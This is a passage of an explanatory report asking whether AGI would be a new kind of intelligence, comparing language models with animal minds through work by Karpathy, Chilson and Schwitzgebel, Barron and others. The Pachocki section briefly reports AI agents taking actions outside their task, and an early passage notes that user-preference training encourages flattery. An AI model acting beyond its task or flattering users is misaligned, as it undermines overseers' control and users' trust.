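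In the same interview, Karpathy said that animals do very little reinforcement learning, and that people use it for motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop rather than for solving problems. The dopamine research makes the first claim hard to accept. Reinforcement learning is the part of a model's training that most resembles animal learning, so if Karpathy underestimates its role in animals, he also overestimates how much animals differ from models.

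In November, Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, compared what the two processes select for. Natural selection favours animals that stay alive, reproduce and cope with rivals and allies. He traces fear, anger and the pursuit of status to this, along with the effort that social animals put into working out what others intend. Three other pressures shape a language model:

- Imitating text makes it able to write like almost anyone.
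- Rewards for completed tasks give it an urge to guess what the task is really testing.
- Companies compare versions on large numbers of users and favour the ones that people keep using, which encourages flattery.

The materials and learning algorithms also differ, but Karpathy considers these pressures most important because of their long-run effects. The longer selection or training continues, the closer its products should come to whatever it rewards, so two systems under different pressures could look alike at first but end up very different.

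The argument is that AGI would have new inner workings and abilities because it would have a new origin. This depends on the premise that different rewards require different minds, which is only partly true. An animal looking for food and a network predicting the next line of a detective story both do better if they can keep track of who is where and what causes what.

Karpathy's main prediction about abilities is that language models will be more uneven than animals. An animal that fails at an important task may die, so selection pushes animals towards all-round competence, but a model survives even if it can't count the letter *r* in "strawberry". A more immediate explanation for that failure is that the model receives the word as one or a few tokens rather than ten letters. Animals also fail badly when conditions change. Newly hatched sea turtles head for the brightest horizon, which used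 to be the sea, so near a town they may crawl towards the street lights instead. Selection made them competent on beaches like those where their ancestors hatched, and Karpathy's argument gives no reason to expect competence in other conditions.

### The space of possible minds

The idea of a space of possible minds, which Karpathy uses, is much older than language models. As Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, the computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. He wanted the study of minds to include what researchers had learned about animals and computers. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote. Sloman saw a space with many discontinuities, rather than a smooth continuum or a single line between things with minds and things without.

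Later writers described the range of possible minds in more detail. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes extraterrestrial minds and biological minds that could have evolved but never did. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and proves that there are infinitely many. In an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writing, Eliezer Yudkowsky draws all of humanity as a tiny dot among possible minds, since members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much from one another.

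If there are infinitely many possible minds, a new one is unremarkable in itself. The important questions are how much it differs from known minds and which of Sloman's discontinuities separate it from them. Some of these discontinuities could separate an AGI from people while others do not. AGI might also be several new kinds of intelligence rather than one. Yudkowsky compares having a word for AI to having a word "for everything that isn't a duck". Two AGIs built in different ways could differ from each other more than either differs from us.

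Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recommend a "Copernican" view of intelligence. Astronomers once put the Earth at the centre of the universe and later learned that it was one planet among many. Klowden and Tao suggest that human and artificial intelligence likewise belong to one category, though with many distinctive differences. This is compatible with Karpathy's view, because one category can contain different kinds. Astronomers class both Jupiter and the Earth as planets, for example, but count gas giants as a different kind of planet.

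### Familiar and strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us, and strange to the degree that it doesn't. They admit that these terms are centred on humans and think it better to say so openly. "Us" also needs specifying, because an office worker may find a hunter-gatherer's intelligence less familiar than a neighbour's.

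An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. It can be one without the other. The Turing test, for example, checks only for outward familiarity in conversation. This report treats outward strangeness as a new pattern of abilities, and inward strangeness as new inner workings, if no other animal shares them.

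Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of an AI getting familiar results by an unfamiliar process is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet a network that had labelled it correctly then mislabels it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the networks were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, although critics had concluded from the mistakes that such networks understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this an alien reasoning process and compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack intelligence.

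The experiment is good evidence that these networks don't see as people do, but weaker evidence that they differ from all animals. Some flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and people can't. If a bee sorted flowers by those markings, its choices would also seem inexplicable to us.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel rank dogs, octopuses and AI from most to least familiar. Dogs are fairly familiar. Octopuses are much less so, because they evolved in a very different environment and have a very different cognitive architecture, and we struggle even to understand their goals. But an octopus still has a body, finds its way around the natural world, and looks for food and mates. An AI does none of this by nature. It isn't an organism, evolution did not shape it, and its goals come from its makers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore call AI the strangest intelligence we have met so far.

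The ranking is convincing for needs and ways of life, but less so for abilities. A language model can discuss a novel, explain a joke or find the mistake in a proof, and no octopus can do any of these. On those tasks, the model is much closer than the octopus to an educated person. To say that AI is stranger overall, one has to weigh the need for food that humans share with octopuses against the language they share with the model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence because any weighting of so many different abilities would be arbitrary. A single scale of strangeness seems to have the same problem.

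Strangeness is also a matter of degree, as they say, so it doesn't amount to a difference in kind. Their stronger point is that all animals share a common history that AI does not. That is true no matter who makes the comparison, since octopuses and humans have ancestors in common and neither has any in common with a machine.

### Pachocki's "alien mind"

Some people at the companies building AI hold this view. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Training produces a system so complex that developers have to study it by experiment, much as neuroscientists study a brain. He thinks its intelligence cannot be directly compared to a human's.

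Pachocki is concerned about safety. He argues that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, nobody can assume it will follow human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would. He cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and contrary to the spirit of what they had learned.

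That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't distinguish AI from animals. A dog that has learned not to take food from the table may still take it from the kitchen counter. Pachocki compares machines only with humans, and by that standard a dog's grasp of human principles is also alien.

If Pachocki is right about how current models grow, their developers are in some ways closer to parents than to the designers Sutton described, because they can produce an intelligence without fully knowing how it works.

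People also use "alien" for quite different properties, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out. An AI might have an unfamiliar range of abilities, goals at odds with ours, or ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once they hear them. The paper focuses on a stronger possibility, that a model might use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. This goes beyond differences between languages. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, but an English speaker can easily learn what they mean.

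In support, they argue mathematically that an idealised network has more possible internal distinctions than finite descriptions could name. They accept that only experiments can show whether trained models actually use any of the distinctions that cannot be named. Even a positive result would not show that AI is unique, because the same argument applies to an equally idealised brain. A bat, for example, may well sort echoes in ways that no human concept captures.

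### Properties that no animal has

Some animals share some of the strange features of AGI discussed so far. It is harder to find animals that share the properties a digital system has because it is software. The properties below mostly concern how such a system exists, but some also affect what it can do.

**Exact copying.** A copy of a model has the same weights as the original, and so has everything the original learned in training. This is a new way of existing. Even genetically identical animals, such as the quadruplets that nine-banded armadillos usually give birth to, each have to learn for themselves. But copies of a model also share the same blind spots, so an altered photograph that fools one will fool them all, a problem that animal populations mostly avoid.

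**Many instances running at once.** Claude's subagents in the attempt on the Riemann hypothesis all started from the same weights. An ant colony also has many bodies working on one job, but each ant has its own brain and past. Running many instances is therefore another new way of existing. It can also change the pattern of abilities, since sixty instances can explore more ideas in a day than one can. But a research team can do the same, so compared with groups of people the gain in ability is one of degree.

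AI systems also exist in a new way because they can be restored to an earlier state. Developers can save a model together with its conversation, let it continue, and then go back to the saved point and try something else. Pausing alone is less unusual. Wood frogs freeze in winter, their hearts stop, and they thaw in spring, but they can't return to the state they were in the previous autumn. Restoring a system lets an experimenter ask it the same question a thousand times and get a first reaction every time. With an animal, the first trial changes the animal before the second.

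Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, while neuroscientists can reach only some of an animal's neurons. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers found a pattern of activity linked to a model's refusing requests. Removing the pattern made the model refuse much less often, and adding it made refusals more common. Researchers can also interfere with brains, as Steinberg did with dopamine neurons in rats, and better instruments might narrow the gap. The difference therefore seems to be one of degree in how accessible the system is, and it only weakly supports the view that AGI would be new in how it exists.

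Sutton expects digital minds to share what they learn by copying weights. Patel's point about DNA explains why animals can't do this, since a brain has no way to write its connections into an egg or sperm cell. People can teach each other instead, but teaching is slow and works badly for skills that nobody can put into words, such as balancing on a bicycle. Combining what two digital copies have learned separately is harder than copying weights from one to the other, because the changes can interfere with each other. Sharing is itself part of the way of existing, but of the five properties it probably has the most effect on the pattern of abilities, since all the copies can gain what one learns.

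None of these properties shows that a system thinks in a new way. The simulated mouse brain from earlier would have all five and still think like a mouse, and a spreadsheet program has most of them without thinking. But the properties don't depend on text, rewards or any particular training method, so almost any AGI that runs on ordinary computers would have them. This makes them a safer basis for predictions about AGI than the quirks of current models.

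### What follows for moral standing

Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw two contrasting conclusions about how people should treat AI. If intelligence matters morally in itself, a system could matter even though its intelligence is nothing like ours. But perhaps intelligence matters only as a sign of something else, such as the capacity to feel. Someone who sees a crow solve a difficult puzzle may reasonably take this as a hint that the crow has feelings, because the two often seem to go together in animals. They might not go together in a strange intelligence, so we could infer little about whether it had feelings from even brilliant problem-solving.

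Copying adds a problem that has never arisen in animal ethics. If a thousand instances of one model are running, it isn't clear whether they are one individual or a thousand. A rule such as one vote per person would reward whoever made the most copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that many human rights and legal protections don't make sense for digital beings, and vice versa.

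It can be hard to say whether an AI agent is still the same agent, even when it hasn't been copied. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes the contents of an agent's self, such as its memories and goals, from the way the agent uses them. On this account, if a company moved an agent's memories to a different model, the same self might survive if the memories still guided decisions as before. If the new model stored the memories but ignored them, the contents would remain but their role would have changed. Similar questions can arise about people with brain injuries, but nobody has ever moved a person's memories into another brain.

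These are mostly questions for the future. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which is about systems whose traits make them look like candidates for moral concern, describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical.

### The problem of human writing

Karpathy himself raised the strongest objection to his contrast. He called language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but immediately added that the contact is muddled because the models learn from things that humans made. Having learned nearly everything they know from human writing, the models are less alien than the phrase "first contact" suggests.

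How much this matters depends on what imitation produces, and Pierucci and colleagues describe two views of that. On one, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed, a model learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. The model would then be more human than its origin suggests, and ordinary psychological terms would describe the assistant's beliefs and habits fairly well. On the other view, the underlying network is itself an agent that only plays the assistant. It would then be more alien than its conversation suggests, and its real psychology could be inscrutable.

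Neither view brings back the idea of a mind unrelated to animals. Even if a language model is like an actor, it needs a good deal of information about the character it plays, and that information came from people. Animal evolution is therefore indirectly part of the model's history, because natural selection produced human brains, which produced the text used to train it.

### Birds and aeroplanes

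Different origins can also lead to similar results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention that flight evolved separately in several lineages, by different means each time. Karpathy suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds, meaning that they could stay permanently unlike animals and still change the world. But his comparison also supports the opposite conclusion, because a plane stays up by the same aerodynamics as a gliding gull, even though it is built rather than hatched and can't perch on a branch.

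Some similarities between models and brains may have come about this way. Karpathy told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he finds the analogies between language models and humans surprising, since developers weren't trying to build a brain. He compared a model's knowledge from training to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago, and the text in front of it to human working memory. Patel, the podcast's host, calculated the difference for Llama 3, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The model stores about 0.07 bits for each training token but about 320 kilobytes for each new token in a conversation, roughly 35 million times as much.

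A vague, compressed memory paired with a detailed, temporary one could suit any system that encounters far more information than it can keep. But this analogy is loose and doesn't show whether memory works the same way inside networks and brains. Direct comparisons of the two are better evidence on that.

### Whether AGI will resemble today's models

Karpathy thinks developers could gradually train the language models he calls ghosts to be more like animals. The two would then differ only in where they started. He considers it just as possible that the models will become even less like animals.

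Sutton and Javed want agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us", as Sequoia Capital puts it, and they call training on synthetic data a big mistake. If they succeed, their agents would lack what language models learn from humans, which makes those models familiar. The agents might behave less like humans because they would learn more like animals. Pachocki expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of developing their successors. Those successors would be even further removed from natural selection, and developers might understand them less well than current models.

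So Karpathy's three pressures may not apply to the first undisputed AGI. Its inner workings and abilities could be closer to an animal's or further away, depending on choices developers haven't yet made.

Karpathy also assumes that humans and squirrels belong in the same small cloud because the same process made them both. But much of what language models learn from is human culture, which squirrels lack. If culture has already taken people far outside that cloud, they might have more in common, at least in abilities, with a language model trained on their writing than with a squirrel.

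## Whether humans already broke with other animals

If human thought differs in kind from that of other animals, a new kind of intelligence has already appeared at least once. AGI could then be a second new kind, or it could be a copy of the human kind, because today's language models learn from human writing. But if Darwin was right that humans and other animals differ only in degree, AGI would be either the first new kind of intelligence or an extension of the kind that humans and other animals share.

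### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin’s mistake*, accept that humans evolved from other apes without any unbridgeable gap. They argue that this biological continuity hides an equally deep discontinuity between human and animal minds. Many animals notice perceptual relations, such as two shapes looking alike. In their view, only humans reason about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. A nest looks nothing like a doghouse, so the child has to see that the bird and the dog play the same role.

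Penn and colleagues think this ability partly explains what is special about human language, logic, culture and understanding of other minds. They also think neither language nor culture alone can explain the difference between human and animal minds. On this view, Patel's Arctic hunters could build up knowledge over generations partly because their minds already worked differently from a squirrel's.

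Psychologists often test for the ability with relational matching. An animal sees a sample pair of shapes. If the two shapes are identical (AA), it has to choose another identical pair (BB) over a mixed pair (CD). If they differ (EF), the right choice is another mixed pair (GH). The correct pair shares no shape with the sample, so the animal can't succeed by picking a shape it has just seen.

In 2001, Fagot and colleagues gave two baboons and two humans a version in which each display held 16 icons, either all alike or all different. Both species learned the task and could still do it with new icons. Cutting the sample from 16 icons to two hardly affected the humans. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

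Penn and colleagues explain this odd pattern by supposing that the baboons judged how varied each display was. Entropy is one measure of variety:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the display that consists of icon *i*. If all the icons are alike, H is 0, however many there are. Sixteen different icons give an H of 4, but two different icons give only 1, which is harder to tell from 0. An animal that relied on variety should therefore struggle on the same trials the baboons failed. It could pass the original task with the rule "if the sample varies little, choose the display that varies little", without comparing one relation with another.

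Other results suggest that animals don't carry an idea of sameness from one task to the next. One group of baboons had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. They still needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they could reliably judge whether two new objects belonged to the same category.

The best-known possible exception is a chimpanzee named Sarah. In 1981, Gillan and colleagues reported that she recognised that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. She also solved analogies between geometric figures, but later tests showed that she was tracking how many features changed within each pair, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling. Nobody has repeated the padlock result, and Sarah had handled those objects so often that it is hard to know what she had learned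 about them.

### Replies from comparative psychologists

In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) replied that nobody yet knew which early experiences lead to relational thought in humans. Animals might do better if they had those experiences too.

Wasserman later worked on a crow experiment that fits this suggestion. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues first taught two hooded crows to match identical things, such as a colour with the same colour. They then showed the birds pairs of shapes for the first time, mixing familiar identity problems with relational ones, in which neither choice contained anything from the sample. On the relational problems, the crows got food whatever they chose, so the rewards couldn't teach them the answer. In the first sessions with size, shape and colour, the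 two birds together chose the matching relation on 56 of 72 trials (78 percent), and they did no better on the identity problems.

Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues report in *Analogical reasoning in amazons* that Amazon parrots have since passed a similar test. The crow experiment shows that an animal doesn't need thousands of rewarded trials on relational problems before it can solve them. But it doesn't rule out that the crows relied on how varied each pair of shapes was. Two identical shapes always have an entropy (a measure of variety) of 0 and two different shapes an entropy of 1, so a crow that could tell the two levels apart would pass. Smirnova and colleagues consider it premature to suggest that crows process the relations as humans do.

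A better test would require an animal to match a place in one arrangement to the corresponding place in another, because the animal couldn't use variety as a clue. *Darwin's mistake* describes an experiment of this sort with seven chimpanzees. They watched someone hide a miniature can of soda in a scale model, then looked for the real can in the full-sized space. Most succeeded when each hiding place looked different. When the hiding places differed only in position, two of the seven did better than chance. Even those two may have memorised which spot in the model matched which spot in the full-sized space, since the four locations never changed.

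Researchers also disagree about where the human advantage lies. Some have suggested that other animals already attend to relations and that humans are special because they can focus on and compare objects. Martin-Ordas (2023), in *Relational reasoning in wild bumblebees revisited*, found that bumblebees also favoured matching objects over matching relations, though only when the objects were far apart. That result is evidence against this suggestion, not against the view of Penn and colleagues. Martin-Ordas (2025), in *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees*, notes that researchers still usually consider analogy a rather unique human ability.

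Researchers have also proposed that humans have a unique ability in geometry. *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision* describes an experiment in which children, adults and Himba people without Western-style schooling found the odd one out more easily among squares than among irregular four-sided figures, but baboons did not. A standard image-recognition network predicted the baboons' performance well. To predict the humans' performance, the researchers had to add a model that counted properties such as right angles and parallel sides.

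Crows seem to share the human pattern. Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025), in *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, trained two carrion crows to peck the odd one out of six shapes, then showed them only four-sided figures. On their first 60 trials, one bird was right 48 percent of the time and the other 57 percent, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing. Over the whole experiment, both did better with more regular figures. The comparison with baboons is imperfect because the crows had stricter training and their odd figures were more distorted. If it holds up, though, crows have an ability that baboons lack, and humans and crows probably evolved it independently. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* notes that data on other primates are scarce.

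The gap between humans and other animals also looks wider than it once was. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a commentary whose title refers to traits found in only one lineage, attributes the apparent discontinuity to the extinction of all our close hominid relatives. If every medium-sized dog disappeared, Great Danes and Chihuahuas might look like two kinds of animal. Neanderthals and earlier hominids may have had part of the human ability to reason about relations, in which case the difference would be one of degree. Or the ability may work only when all its parts are present. Because Neanderthals are extinct, researchers cannot test them with a matching task to find out.

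Even comparisons between living species are difficult. Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, point out that captive adult chimpanzees and human children differ in age, experience and upbringing as well as species. This weakens the evidence for a break between humans and apes. They add that two species can perform equally well by different mechanisms, which makes equal performance weaker evidence against a break.

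Penn and colleagues describe the break partly in terms of degree. They write that humans come much closer than other animals to a "physical symbol system", Allen Newell's term for a system that builds and rearranges structures of symbols according to rules. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) conclude in *Darwin's triumph*, their reply to the commentaries, that their view is closer to Darwin's than those of many of their contemporaries.

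Their standard implies that humans became more like computers as they moved away from other animals, because ordinary computers are physical symbol systems. Language models are a different case, because nobody wrote rules for their reasoning. But their results in mathematics are hard to explain by anything like the baboons' shortcut. Proving something about 3-SAT requires keeping track of the role each variable and condition plays, and measuring how varied the symbols look would be useless for that.

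Current models also seem capable of relational reasoning. If that ability is what set humans apart from other animals, AGI's abilities would differ from those of other animals in the same way human abilities do. Its inner workings might still be new, for the reason Abdai and Miklósi give.

### Five kinds of nervous system

Besides relational reasoning, researchers have proposed many other abilities as the great human advance, including grammar, the use of symbols and the ability to share goals. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, distrust such lists because they tend to favour whatever makes humans unusual. They also see a problem in explaining how the abilities evolved. If an ability was useful from the start, ordinary natural selection explains it and there is no need to speak of a major transition. If it became useful only later, its later benefits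 can't explain why it evolved, because natural selection can't act on future benefits.

They look instead for changes in how information moves through a nervous system, and propose that there have been at least five:

| Type | Example | How information flows | What it helped make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Hydra | Nerves connect nearby sensors and muscles, without a brain | Simple learning, such as getting used to a repeated touch |
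| Centralized | Flatworm | A brain gathers signals from the senses and sends commands to the body | Learning that combines several senses |
| Recurrent | Honeybee | Later stages send signals back to earlier ones | Working memory and links between events separated in time |
| Laminated | Crow | Several looping systems run in parallel and interact | Prediction over several timescales |
| Reflective | Human | The brain represents its own flow of control and can change it | Planning how to approach a task, and efficient use of language |

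The contrast between centralized and recurrent brains rests on maps of real nervous systems. In a nematode worm, information mostly flows one way, from the senses to the muscles, a pattern called feed-forward. In a fruit fly, the main pathways form loops, so a signal can keep circulating after its cause has gone. This lets an insect learn that one event follows another.

A brain can be "laminated" without having visible layers. Barron and colleagues think a bird's forebrain, which is organised in clusters, supports the same kind of processing as a mammal's layered cortex. They also class the brains of octopuses and their relatives as laminated.

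The term "reflection" comes from computer science, where it means a program can inspect and modify its own code. People do something similar when they notice that a method isn't working and decide to check the simplest case first. Instructions from other people can also change how someone approaches a task.

#### The test for a major transition

Barron and colleagues count a change as a major transition if it lets an animal's descendants evolve abilities that were impossible, or very unlikely, with the old structure. The first animals to have the change may not be able to do anything new.

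The change also needs an ordinary explanation that holds at the time it happens, and Barron and colleagues usually find one in efficiency. Nervous tissue uses a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its daily energy. A feed-forward network needs extra layers of neurons for extra steps of processing, while a recurrent network can send the signal through the same neurons again, which takes more time but less tissue. Selection could favour recurrent networks just because they save energy, and working memory could evolve later.

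Finally, a transition is hard to undo. A lineage that relies on working memory can't easily return to a brain without loops.

Barron and colleagues picture a tree rather than a ladder, with many lineages doing well with simple nervous systems or none. Each transition in their sequence builds on earlier ones, but the later kinds of brain aren't better in general. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal. Honeybees find their way around after a few short learning flights, and a small animal with a short life would gain little from more flexibility.

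If they are right, humans did break with other animals, but insects had already broken with worms in the same sense, and AGI might be a sixth transition rather than a second. The number depends on where one starts counting. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, adds a "transition zero", in which unspecialised cells began to coordinate their behaviour before there were any neurons. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka divide the same history by kinds of learning. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, argues that the two schemes complement each other.

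As Barron and colleagues admit, the account is also partly speculative because brains don't fossilise. They want to show how such transitions could have happened and to suggest hypotheses for others to test.

### Artificial networks that learn grammars

One such hypothesis is that changing a network's wiring alone can change what it is able to learn. In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition* (2025), Voudouris, Barron and colleagues tested this on small artificial networks, whose size and wiring they could control exactly.

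The networks had to learn seven types of artificial grammar, which are sets of rules about which strings of letters are allowed. Every string had 12 letters, drawn from an alphabet of six. Under the simplest grammars, only certain letters could appear next to each other. Under the most complex, each letter determined which letters could come four places later. The researchers trained each network on allowed and forbidden strings, then tested it on strings it had not seen.

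They compared three designs:

- A feed-forward network received all 12 letters at once and gave its answer after a single pass.
- A plain recurrent network moved along the string and carried an internal state from each step to the next.
- A gated recurrent network worked in the same way but could also regulate how much of its earlier state to keep.

The gated networks did best on all seven types of grammar. After adjusting for size and other differences, the researchers estimated that gated networks were between 0.66 and 3.73 percentage points more accurate than feed-forward networks. The largest gain came with the most complex grammar, where accuracy rose from 92.77 to 96.50 percent, cutting the number of mistakes by about half.

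Plain recurrent networks generally did slightly worse than feed-forward ones, probably because they are hard to train. Loops offer an advantage only to a system that can learn to use them. Voudouris and colleagues compare the difficulty of training to the barrier that a lineage has to cross in a major transition.

The researchers also built versions of each design that split the middle layers into separate channels, to imitate lamination. This didn't help, and on the three most complex types of grammar the split networks did slightly worse, by about half a percentage point or less. The result isn't strong evidence against lamination in animals, because the artificial channels came together only at the end, whereas the parallel systems in a bird's brain interact throughout. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that lamination may need a way to coordinate the channels, or harder tasks, before it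 becomes useful.

The experiment supports the idea that wiring matters, but a gain of a few points is a difference of degree. The case for a difference in kind depends more on which inputs each design can accept. A feed-forward network of this sort has a fixed number of places for letters, while a recurrent network can take a string piece by piece. When Voudouris and colleagues let a recurrent network see all 12 letters at once, its advantage disappeared. Because every string was the same length, the experiment didn't test whether the networks could apply a rule to longer strings, where loops might matter more.

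An earlier study, *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019), tested humans and both types of network on four grammars. Both types could learn the grammars from the same number of examples as the humans, but the recurrent networks performed more like the humans at every level of complexity.

### Applying the test to machines

When the theory of five transitions appeared in 2023, Science in Public's press release *A path to cognition* suggested that AI had a long way to go before it could join the list. Barron and colleagues discuss animals and mention computers only in passing, although they allow that their idea could extend to other systems that process information. The following application to language models extends their test and is not one of their findings.

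Computers had reflection long before language models existed. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so a program can rewrite its own instructions. Barron and colleagues point this out and add that programmers rarely use this ability. But a program doesn't automatically have every ability of the hardware it runs on. A calculator app, for example, isn't reflective just because the phone could rewrite the app's code.

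While producing a single token, a standard language model is feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through its layers once, in one direction, roughly as they do in a nematode. The model then adds the new token to its input and runs again, so the complete system has a loop. The loop is unusual because only the chosen token goes from the end of the network back to the beginning, whereas later stages of an insect's brain can send rich patterns of activity back to earlier ones.

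A model that writes out its reasoning can repeat that narrow loop as many times as the problem needs, which is the advantage Barron and colleagues attribute to recurrence. The loop also gives the model a kind of reflection. When a model writes "check the small cases first" and then does so, it has represented its own flow of control in words and changed it. Claude's use of subagents on the Riemann hypothesis went further, since one instance planned and assigned the work of others. People do the same with plans and instructions, and the models learned how from human writing, so in this respect AGI would copy the human transition.

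Reflection in animals evolved in brains that already had feedback loops and parallel systems throughout. A language model has a form of reflection even though its network is feed-forward within each step, and that combination is new. If the first AGI is built this way, its inner workings will be unlike any animal's, even if it can do the same things as a person.

Whether this is a major transition depends on what it makes possible later. Humans can change how they approach a task, but they can't redesign their children's brains. An AI system that could revise its own weights, or develop its own successor as Pachocki expects AI increasingly to do, would apply reflection to its physical structure as well as to its plans. That ability is the best candidate for a sixth transition because it would affect what could come later about as directly as anything could. Current models usually lack it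 because people decide when and how to change their weights.

The history of language models fits another part of the test well. Engineers introduced the present design in 2017 for machine translation. One of its main attractions was faster training, because it could process all the words of a text at once, whereas a recurrent network has to take them in order. Most of its abilities came later. But machines don't meet the requirement that a transition be hard to undo, because engineers keep old designs and can return to them. Engineers can also choose a design for its future benefits, which natural selection never does.

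### Humans and AI as one individual

AGI might also take part in a transition without being a new kind of mind on its own. Biologists often use "major transition" to mean the formation of new individuals, as in the cell mergers that Agüera y Arcas takes as his model. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Michael Hochberg and Paul Rainey have asked whether humans and AI could merge in a comparable way. They set a stricter condition than Agüera y Arcas does, requiring the combination to vary, reproduce and pass on its organisation so that natural selection could act on the whole.

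Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three routes AI might take. AI systems might persist for a long time and change the conditions under which people live and reproduce, without reproducing themselves. They might instead form their own lineages and enter partnerships with humans. Or parents might hand AI down to their children as part of the children's development. Only the second and third routes could produce a combined human-AI individual. Rainey places today's language models on the first route because companies retrain and update them, but the models don't have offspring in the Darwinian sense.

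Such an individual would exist in a new way but wouldn't necessarily think in a new way. Saberi argues for separating transitions in individuality from transitions in cognition because different criteria define them. A person who inherited an AI system from a parent might use it much as people use chatbots now, even if biologists counted the person and the system as one individual.

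## Whether intelligence has one scale or many dimensions

When Darwin wrote that humans and other animals differ in degree, he compared them one faculty at a time. Many people instead imagine a single scale, with worms near the bottom, then mice, apes and people. If that scale exists, an AGI that surpasses an animal can only be further along it. If intelligence has many dimensions, an AGI could have a combination of strengths and weaknesses that no animal has. The question mainly affects whether AGI would have a new pattern of abilities, since its origin or way of existing could be new on either view.

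One scale would describe minds well if minds that were strong in one ability tended to be strong in the others, because a single number would then carry a lot of information about all their abilities. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in people for over a century, and biologists have looked for it in other animals.

### General intelligence within a species

People who do well on one cognitive test usually do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman observed. Researchers measure this tendency by finding the weighted total of test scores that captures the most variation between individuals. In humans, that total estimates a general factor called *g*, which typically accounts for about 40 percent of the variation. The rest comes from narrower abilities and the peculiarities of each test.

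*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the search in other animals for a general factor like the one found in humans. The best evidence comes from mice. A general factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in their performance on a standard set of five tasks, which includes finding the way through a maze and telling smells apart. Mice with high scores were also better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the familiar ones, which looks more like reasoning than simple learning. In a study of 30 rhesus macaques, a general factor accounted for 48 percent of the variation across six tasks, and scores on it declined with age.

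The evidence from apes is mixed. Esther Herrmann and colleagues analysed 15 tasks they had given to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and found no general factor in either species. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 similar tasks to 99 chimpanzees and did find one, which was still present when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Herrmann's tasks did not reveal a general factor even in children, so the same result in chimpanzees is only weak evidence that chimpanzees lack one.

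The percentages sound more impressive than they are, because the best weighted total always captures some of the variation, even when the tests have nothing in common. Suppose there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, which is 0 for unrelated tests and 1 for tests that rank everyone identically with perfect regularity. If *r* isn't negative, the best total then accounts for this share of the variation:

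share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, gathered 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that average, an animal's score on one test predicts only about 3 percent of the variation in another. A single factor would explain 20 percent of the variation across five tests even if the tests were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.185 between tests, it would explain about 35 percent, which is in the middle of the usual range for mice. The seemingly high percentages and the low average correlation may therefore largely reflect the same facts.

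Poirier and colleagues conclude that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak. One reason for caution is that unreliable tests lower the correlations between scores. An animal that isn't hungry may ignore a puzzle it could easily solve, so animals' abilities may be more closely related than their scores. But some results don't look like general intelligence. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* describes pheasants whose scores on four tasks were weakly correlated, in some cases negatively. The combined score that captured the most variation still accounted for 35 percent of it, compared with the 25 percent expected if the four tasks were unrelated.

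More recent work has continued to find general factors. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, extended the search to pigeons, partly because researchers can do experiments on an animal's brain that they can't do on a person's.

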